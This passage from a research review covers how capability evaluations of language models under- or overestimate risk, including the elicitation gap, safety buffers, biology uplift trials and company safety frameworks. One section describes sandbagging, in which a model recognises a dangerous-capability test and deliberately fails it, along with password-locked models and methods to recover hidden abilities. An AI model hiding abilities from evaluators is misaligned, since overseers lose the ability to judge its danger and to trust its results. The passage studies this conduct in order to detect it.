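The no-CoT condition is unlike any time limit for people. A student with ten seconds can spend them all on one step, and can take longer over a hard question than an easy one. A model that must answer in one token gets one forward pass, which limits it to the same number of sequential steps on every question. The no-CoT condition may therefore rule out some kinds of work almost completely and hardly affect others.

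Cheng, Cao and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (EMNLP 2025). In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour, and the model has to work out what she earns in 50 minutes. It must formulate the calculation, 12 × (50/60), and then carry it out. The researchers tested these two skills separately in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one version, they supplied the calculation and asked for the result. In two others, they asked only for the calculation, with either the original numbers or letters in their place.

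Without a chain of thought, the models were much better at setting up calculations than at carrying them out. Written reasoning mainly improved the arithmetic, as these average gains for four of the models show.

| What the model had to do | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 points |
| Carry out a given calculation | 58.7 points |
| Formulate the calculation with numbers | 17.6 points |
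| Formulate the calculation with letters | 6.7 points |

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the small gains in formulation. The largest Qwen model got about 77% of the letter versions right, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it gained only 1.3 points.

This suggests that the condition changes what a test measures as well as how difficult it is. As an invented example, suppose model A formulates 60% of problems correctly and gets 50% of calculations right without written reasoning, while model B formulates 90% correctly and gets 30% of calculations right. If the two skills are independent, A solves 30% of the problems and B solves 27%. If both models get 95% of calculations right when they write out their reasoning, A solves 57% and B solves about 86%. A test of "mathematical reasoning" can therefore measure mostly calculation in the first condition and mostly formulation in the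 second.

However, a ban on reasoning before the answer restricts formulation less than it restricts arithmetic, which could account for some of the difference between them. The answer to an arithmetic question is a short number, but a formula such as (x·z + z + z/y + 9)/3 takes many tokens, and the model can build each part on what it has already written.

An experiment on Llama-3 8B partly answers this objection. While the model was working on a problem that called for 5 + 3, the researchers replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a problem about x − y. The model's preferred answer switched from 8 to 2, so it had evidently applied subtraction to the original numbers before writing anything. The choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14 of the model's 32, and the calculation around layer 18. This is good evidence that a model can formulate a problem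 silently, at least when the problem has one or two steps.

The results differ for longer sequences. To look for signs of planning ahead, Xu, Yu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in the chain of thought (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, ICML 2026). One of their 12 tasks, Parity, asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a Qwen2.5 model trained on these tasks, the probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. The results for Qwen3-32B were similar.

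On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often extract some information about the answer from the first few tokens. The researchers used this to let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early signal was strong. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

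A probe can miss information that is there, and a model that is about to count the digits in writing doesn't have to count them beforehand. On almost all of the tasks, the early probes did worse than the same model did when it had to answer at once, so models can evidently do more silently when they must than they do when they are free to write. On Parity, however, models still scored close to chance when they had to answer at once. Two models could both score 50% on Parity in the no-CoT condition and differ greatly with written reasoning, whereas on a knowledge test both conditions might rank them almost identically.

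### Do models change places?

Psychometric models describe how people in a population differ. Cronbach and Warrington's index, for example, needs the scores of many test takers. A dangerous capability evaluation often concerns one new model, and researchers can't compute a correlation across models from just one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) avoids the problem by defining a success rate only for a stated protocol, harness and budget, rather than as an intrinsic property of the model. That is a sound way to report a score, but it doesn't show whether two configurations test the same ability, which researchers can only find out by running many models in both.

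*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven token budgets from 64 to 4,096 and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3 70B scored 62.4% with 256 tokens and gpt-oss-20b scored 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b scored highest of the four, at 94.9%. The leading model also changed with the budget on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, although the leads at the largest budget there could be due to chance.

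This is the Ana and Ben case again, but a wordy model can also drop in the ranking just because it runs out of tokens. On competition mathematics with a 4,096-token limit, gpt-oss had the best overall score, but Qwen3-32B had the best score on the problems that all four models finished. Which model is better depends on whether the tester cares about answering within the token budget or answering at all.

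The same study reports that 3–19% of items went from right to wrong as the budget grew, even among finished answers, and attributes this to overthinking. Small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers seem a likelier cause. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the budget only set where the output stopped, so a model that finished within 512 tokens should write exactly the same answer with 1,024.

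### Do newer models get a differential boost?

On AISI's cyber challenges, newer models gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens. This resembles the differential boost some students get from extra exam time, except that the models that gained more were already ahead.

Percentage points can exaggerate such a difference. Suppose a larger budget multiplies every model's odds of success on a task by 2.7. A newer model that starts at 50% rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points, while an older one that starts at 5% rises to about 12%, a gain of 7. The older model gains fewer points only because it starts closer to zero.

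Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, used a scale based on log-odds, which reduces this problem. They treated each combination of model and thinking level as a separate examinee and fitted the scale to 53 examinees and 820 reasoning problems. Going from low to high thinking raised GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.4 by 0.62 each. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92, so the gain varies between models, but these results give no sign that newer models generally gain more. The problems take only a single turn, though, and each company decides what "low" and "high" mean. Newer models could still benefit more from large budgets on long cyber tasks.

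The measured boost from written reasoning also depends on how the direct answers it is compared with were obtained. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting direct answers from 29 open models. The first requested the final answer alone. The second forced a short answer by beginning it for the model and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. Many models reasoned in writing even when asked not to. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested separately with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of competition mathematics questions. Written reasoning appeared to raise its score by 2.7 points over its requested answers, but by 16.0 points over its forced ones.

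Measuring gains from requested answers instead of forced answers reversed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of all pairs. It also changed whether stronger models appeared to gain more. On the competition problems, a model whose forced answers were 10 points more accurate than another's gained about 11 points more from written reasoning. With requested answers, a 10-point difference went with an extra gain of only 0.3 points. On grade-school problems, stronger models gained more by one measure and less by the other. A tester who only asks a model not to reason can therefore miss a differential boost or find one in the wrong direction.

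The most useful check on AISI's cyber result would be to pick tasks on which an older and a newer model do equally well with a small budget, and then raise the budget for both. If the newer model then does better than the older one, the small budget was limiting it more.

### One ability or several?

Psychometricians would frame the whole question as one of measurement invariance. In the definition that *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes from the psychometrician William Meredith, a score is invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. With reasoning conditions in place of groups, one first has to allow for the fact that written reasoning makes most items easier. A simple model that does so is

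ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(θ + g − b)

P is the chance that a model solves an item. θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is sharpness, as in van der Linden's equation for correct answers. The boost g is zero in the no-CoT condition and positive with written reasoning or tools.

If a single value of g for each condition fits every model and every item, the conditions measure one ability at different levels of difficulty. Changing the condition then leaves the ranking of models and the ranking of items the same. For example, suppose that without written reasoning a model solves a long sum 20% of the time and a riddle 50% of the time. If written reasoning multiplies both odds by four, the rates become 50% and 80%, and the riddle is still easier. If the rate for the sum instead rises to 95% and the rate for the riddle stays at 50%, written reasoning has changed what makes an item hard. A consistent pattern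 like this across many items and models would show that the conditions measure different abilities.

A change in the ranking of models is weaker evidence, because g might differ between models but be the same for every item. Each model would then move up the same scale by a different amount, and Llama and gpt-oss could change places without any change in the construct. A researcher has to look at the items to tell whether the construct changed.

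*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the same models translated versions of a test and checks whether the items keep their order of difficulty. It avoids the standard method, which compares groups of equal ability, because the language of a test itself affects how well models do. Reasoning conditions also affect how well models do, so comparing the order of items would help there too. Such a study would need many models. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the ordinary item response model gave unusable estimates with only 50.

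The best argument for a single ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. But when a sample includes both weak and very strong models, almost any two tests will correlate, just as height and vocabulary do among children aged 5 to 15. The analysis also compared benchmarks, not reasoning conditions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) notes that a single ability score can't reveal whether it mixes separate constructs.

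Tests with different amounts of written reasoning plausibly measure something close to one ability. Patel and colleagues assumed that each problem keeps its difficulty at every thinking level, and the overall ranking of models held up in most categories. But going from low to medium thinking helped more than twice as much with spatial and intuitive problems as with problems about following constraints, so the fit is not perfect. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which used questions from the Korean university entrance exam, also found that extra computation could be decisive on hard items and harmful on easy ones, which a single positive boost to ability can't explain.

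The no-CoT condition differs more from the others. Written reasoning greatly improved the models' arithmetic but barely changed their formulation of problems with letters. Models scored near chance on Parity without written reasoning and could do the task with it, while many common-sense questions didn't require it. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lost 3 to 8 points on the law-school admission test, mostly in logical reasoning, when their thinking was switched off. These results suggest that silent and written tests measure overlapping but different abilities, so no single correction is likely to convert a no-CoT score into a score with written reasoning across different kinds of task.

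Tools probably also change what the test measures, but there is much less evidence from individual test items. In the library program, an interpreter lets a model find the bug by trial and error instead of by reading the code. A bug that takes forty steps to trace by reading might then be easier to find than one that takes three steps but appears only on 29 February.

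## How far can incomplete elicitation distort a risk estimate?

A tester ends up with a score from one set of conditions and has to judge what somebody else could do with the same model. The difference between the two is the elicitation gap:

G = C(actor) − C(test)

C(test) is the model's score in the test. C(actor) is the score the same model would get on the same tasks if a stated actor used it, such as a criminal group with $10,000 to spend. G is the difference between the two. If the model scores 52% in the test and would score 60% when used by the group, G is 8 points.

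The formula needs a stated actor because people differ in how much they can get out of a model. AISI lists three differences: skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject (which helps in writing prompts and judging the results), and access to computing power. A model can therefore have a large gap for an intelligence agency and a small one for a teenager. G can also be negative if the tester uses the model better than the actor would.

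### Why a failure proves little

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the prompt, tools or token budget may have held it back. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full ability. A test therefore puts a lower bound on what the model can do, but no upper bound.

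Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. For an attacker with that scaffold and one attempt, G was 66 percentage points. Barnett and Thiergart picked a dramatic case, so we can't infer much from it about the typical gap, but it shows how large a gap can be.

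A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, but it is good evidence only if the tester has reason to think the test would have revealed the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If the test would reveal the ability nine times in ten in a model that has it, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the test would reveal it only three times in ten, a failure lowers the chance only to 41%.

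### A model that passes

Suppose a safety threshold is 60% on a set of 100 cyber tasks, and a model scores 52%. It passes by 8 points, but clearing it is a mistake if an attacker could raise its score to 60%, that is, if G is at least 8 points.

The tester doesn't know G, but may have some idea of its likely size from earlier models. Suppose that attackers get 5 points more than the test on average, and that the gaps follow a bell curve around this average. Then

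P(wrong clearance) = P(G ≥ m) = 1 − Φ((m − μ)/σ)

where m is the margin between the score and the threshold, μ is the average gap, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Margin | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| 15 points | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 20 points | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 7% |

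The average gap, G, is 5 points in every column. If a tester clears a model because it has 8 points to spare and attackers usually gain 5, the chance that the clearance is wrong ranges from small to more than a third, depending on the column. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a margin of μ + 1.64σ, which is about 8, 13 and 21 points in the three columns. A tester who can't narrow down G therefore needs a wide margin even if G is small on average.

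The score is also uncertain. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, a score of 52% has a standard error of about 5 points. Combining this with a σ of 5 gives a total standard deviation of about 7 points, which raises the chance of a wrong clearance at a margin of 8 points from 27% to 34%.

All of this assumes a single attacker. If a hundred groups try to misuse the model and one success is enough to do the harm, the estimate should be based on the best group. If the gap averages 5 points and varies independently between groups with a standard deviation of 5, the best group would typically have a gap of about 17 or 18 points and would get this model to around 70%.

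### Early estimates of the gap

The example leaves open how big G is in practice. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to find out. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, and ten points on a mathematics test may represent a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

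CEG = F′/F

F is the compute used to train the model, and F′ is the compute it would take to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. A CEG of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as training with five times the compute.

For example, one team had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematics word problem and trained a second copy to pick the one most likely to be right. A 6-billion-parameter model with this method beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 26.

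Davidson and colleagues had to interpolate where no such pair of models existed. In a later version of the same method, people checked every step of the practice solutions instead of just the final answer, which raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher without this change. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

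Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. AISI later estimated, apparently from this work, that elicitation is equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. But many of the original figures were lower bounds, so 20 is not an upper limit. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some of the techniques made the model a hundred times as expensive to run.

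The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, which researchers tend to report on benchmarks where their technique works well. The measure is also unreliable when extra training barely improves performance. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on mathematics, the interpolation gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.2 million, which is too large to take literally. CEG is meaningless for tasks that no model can do without a scaffold, including many of those that testers now use to measure cyber abilities.

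A CEG also can't be converted to G in points unless we know how quickly scores on the test rise with training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a CEG of 5 corresponds to 7 points and a CEG of 20 to 13. If it adds 30 points, the same CEGs correspond to 21 and 39 points.

In March 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small website or answering a question that required web research. Using the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the version released in June 2023 completed about 30%. This gain of about 25 percentage points was roughly as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

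They then kept the June model and improved the scaffold. They added tools for browsing and editing files, and then a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to only 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. But METR tried only some of the known techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface. It also tested ordinary tasks, and a developer may have put less work into the skills an attacker would want, leaving them more room for improvement. On the other hand, METR spent only a day or two on getting the raw model to work, so the true gain from OpenAI's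 training is probably somewhat smaller than the 25 points it measured.

Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues counted chain-of-thought prompting as equivalent to a more than ninefold increase in training compute, but current models routinely reason in writing. Researchers now tend to measure the gap directly on current models, as AISI did with token budgets and ARC Prize did with its two harnesses. The results range from no detectable benefit, when METR put Opus 4.5 into Claude Code, to a gain of 37 points for GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3. Because the results vary so much, a single multiplier for all models and tasks would be of little use.

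### Models that hide an ability

So far this section has assumed that the model tries to do well on the evaluation, but it might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and deliberately fails, so that its developer sets up weaker security than is needed. The actor in the formula is then the model itself, which can use abilities that no human tester has found.

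*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that a model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. A safety argument based only on the model's behaviour in tests must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

To test how well elicitation works on a model that doesn't cooperate, researchers hide an ability in a model and then try to recover it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two ways to make such a model. The simpler is a password lock, in which researchers fine-tune the model to answer correctly if the prompt contains a password and incorrectly if it doesn't. The harder version adds "circuit breaking", which also trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is missing. Because the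 researchers have the password, they can measure the model's full ability and see how much of it a technique recovers without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to unlock the password-locked ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably, when researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers.

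*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on password-locked and circuit-broken models. Activation steering changes the numbers passing between the network's layers to push the model towards a certain behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

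The coding result is more worrying for dangerous capability evaluations because attacking a network is much more like writing a program than answering a four-option multiple-choice question. A tester who could only prompt the model would have missed the ability, which is a good reason for developers to let outside testers fine-tune their models.

One problem with fine-tuning is that it can teach a model something new. Suppose a model's score on a set of exploits rises from 20% to 60% after a tester trains it on 500 worked examples. The model may already have had the ability without showing it, or it may have learned it from the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for distinguishing these two cases.

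A more practical clue is that bringing out something a model already has may take a smaller change than teaching it something new. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B, which has a known tendency to express emotional distress. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights and varied the share that training could change. Gemma expressed about as much distress when training could change 5% of these weights as when it could change all of them. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. These are habits of speech, not dangerous skills, so we don't yet know whether the method would work on the exploits.

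Whether training revealed an ability or taught it makes no difference for someone who has the model's weights. They can also train the model on 500 examples, so 60% is the relevant score. The distinction does matter for someone who can only chat with the model, because an ability that the tester taught it poses no threat in that case.

Two further problems limit how much evaluators should rely on fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can't write demonstrations of a skill that no human has, such as finding a kind of security flaw nobody has thought of. And in all of these experiments the researchers introduced the concealment themselves, so a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might do it differently. *What Lies Beyond Perception* suggests also checking for concealment by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but the theory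 predicts that a model concealing an ability would return to its honest answers and so improve. The predicted improvement is smaller for tasks that need more layers of processing, which may include many of the dangerous ones.

### Studies of outdated models

People who estimate risks also read academic papers, many of which test models that are no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, coding, law, education, science and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. Models were compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

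This differs from G because it compares two models. A reader who wants to know what AI can do faces both gaps, since a paper may test an old model and test it badly.

The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one product tier apart, differ by 7.9 points.

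The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full text gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If it took place earlier, the best model available at the time was weaker and the gap was smaller. Assuming a full year between testing and publication gives a median gap of 3.83 points, and assuming no delay gives 14.84. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so these papers could be better than average, but a typical gap well under 10 points seems quite possible.

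Poor reporting makes it hard to know how well the researchers elicited the models they tested. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, about 6% reported whether the model had access to any. Even so, slightly more than half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

The audit found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI performance tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. The models in the negative papers were slightly closer to the best model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

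To illustrate how small handicaps might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and applied nine downgrades, such as removing tools and turning down reasoning, which lowered the score to about 10%. Six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons, and several also switch to an older model, so the drop should not be read as a measurement of the effect of elicitation.

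The audit's warning applies mostly to people who take a sentence such as "AI cannot reliably diagnose patients" from an abstract and use it in a risk assessment. The audit doesn't show that such sentences are false, since nobody reran the studies with better models. It also doesn't cover the evaluations that developers and government institutes run on new models before release, which avoid this kind of delay.

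### Scores that are too high

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks both overestimate and underestimate capability. They overestimate it partly because a task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained on. Benchmark questions leak into training data, sometimes as close paraphrases, and agents with internet access have looked up the answers during a test.

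A modest leak of test tasks into training data can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model would solve 40% of a set of 100 tasks without having seen any of them, but 30 were in its training data and it remembers their solutions. It will then solve those 30 tasks and 28 of the other 70, for a total of 58%. If the threshold is 60%, the model will look borderline when it is actually far below.

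Scoring the best of many attempts raises results too. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20, if the attempts are independent. The 64% figure applies to someone who can try all 20 exploits on a copy of the target's software. But someone with 20 recipes for a chemical and no way to test them has to pick one, with a 5% chance that it works, so G is −59 points for that person.

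Checking answers for correctness can improve a model during training, before it is tested. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a small model on a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles, which raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5%. When they used a Python interpreter to remove the wrong solutions before fine-tuning, the score rose to 38.2%. Most laboratory work has no equivalent of the interpreter, so such gains in programming are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve in biology.

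Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish average performance from best-case performance. Measuring the average takes many runs, which in practice means short, cheap tasks. Tests of best-case performance, which they call open-world evaluations, need only a few runs, but with a large budget and a person who can clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

In the first evaluation, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had reviewed it. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. An automatic benchmark might have counted any of these five as a failure, and so would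 have underestimated the model.

Readers can easily infer too much from a best-case result. One success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the usual statistical standard. If the testers tried several setups and reported only the one that worked, the rate could be even lower. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers who can afford it report how often an agent succeeds within a given budget, alongside its best result.

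Whether a model's best case or its reliability matters more depends on the attack. The best case matters more when a criminal can try a thousand companies and needs to get into only one. If an attack has five steps in a row and no second chances, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete the attack only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so a score of 60% on the separate steps would greatly overstate its chance of success.

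### From benchmarks to the laboratory

The best evidence on how test scores carry over to real people comes from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models scored higher than experts without them.

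But models working alone often did better than novices who had models to help them. Models alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology and 61% on another biology benchmark, while assisted novices scored 25% and 42%. If the novice is the actor, G was roughly −24 points on the first and −18 on the second, though the comparison isn't exact because the novices switched between models. Testers who scored the models alone would have overestimated what these people could do with them. On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices did better, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

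In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, whereas the earlier tasks were done on a screen. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, four completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models.

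Completion rates showed no clear benefit from the models, despite their strong benchmark results, but with only nine completions the trial could have detected only a very large effect. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks in a single statistical model gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement in the chance of success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large one.

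*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Newer models gave more accurate advice. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the mid-2025 models, rather than from a lack of practical skill that text can't teach, so the trial offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

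Benchmarks may have missed these errors because their materials are too clean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a new benchmark partly because existing ones use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. That seems right for the field as a whole, but the direction of the error is easier to guess for a particular actor. A novice who follows a model's advice will probably do worse than the model's score suggests, while a trained virologist who can spot a wrong fragment may well do better.

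### How wide should the margin be?

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start below the level of capability that causes concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which built a buffer into the scoring by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded on only 10% of attempts.

A buffer handles ordinary variation in G much better than rare jumps. In the earlier example, where the gap averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, a 15-point buffer kept the chance of a wrong clearance to about 2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody will publish a scaffold that adds 40 points, which is less than Naptime added. The chance of a wrong clearance rises to about 7%, and doubling the buffer to 30 points would only reduce it to 5%. Only a buffer of more than 40 points would help, and it would hold back many harmless models.

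For jumps of that kind, it makes more sense to keep testing the model after release and be ready to restrict it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer who monitors how people use a model can use a smaller buffer. This works only while the developer controls access. Public weights cannot be withdrawn, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls for elicitation testing before any weights are released. It also recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

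A tester can safely call a score a lower bound only after ruling out errors that inflate it. The model that remembered 30 leaked solutions scored 58% but could really solve only 40%. Adding a 15-point margin to the inflated score would lead the developer to restrict a model that is 20 points below the threshold, and a wider margin would not fix the test.

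## What test conditions do safety frameworks and laws require?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to try to elicit a model's abilities and how wide a safety margin to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework that sets out their approach, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks. Some of the rules are specific enough for an outsider to check, while others leave almost everything to the company.

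### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is the oldest of the three texts and has the most specific rules. In it, OpenAI commits to tests that approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. Testers are supposed to use the model's highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version that almost never refuses test questions on safety grounds. OpenAI may have to train that version separately.

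How much the testers have to do depends on what an adversary can obtain. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model before the test if it plans to release the weights, since anyone who downloads them can do the same. The rule doesn't clearly require fine-tuning for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, and it covers stolen weights only if OpenAI's threat model includes theft.

OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A test that followed the rule can go out of date as soon as a better scaffold is published, as happened with Naptime and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing as needed, but it does not say how many points to add to a score in the meantime.

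Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required testers to spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May of that year, still required testers to use models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and to consider what an attacker might gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

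Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains none of these rules. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence about each model's capabilities and its reasoning about the danger. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that could automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

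Anthropic's own record offers some support for both approaches. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, available on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported finishing one round of tests three days late because staff wanted more time to improve elicitation. It concluded that a three-month schedule encouraged rushed work. It also found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began to track such gaps, but it counted the omission as a shortfall because it had a rule to compare its tests with. The current policy has no specific rule that the same omission would break.

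In version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google says its evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that they assess both the model alone and the systems people will probably build with it. The aim is similar to OpenAI's, but Google decides what is appropriate. Its rules on evaluation mention neither fine-tuning nor model versions without refusals, although "other augmentations" could include both. Google doesn't specify the size of the safety margin, which is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical capability level, but it may test more often or move the alert threshold if models improve faster than expected.

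Google makes an exception for models that could speed up AI research. For other dangerous capabilities, it accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than Google puts into testing, so its tests must be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to use a model for AI research, so it may consider how much its models are speeding up its own work, in addition to test scores. This makes sense because Google's own use of the model is what matters here, so the elicitation gap should be small. However, this evidence wouldn't cover uses that nobody at Google had tried.

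| Test condition | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Highest-capability settings | No rule | "Appropriate" inference compute |
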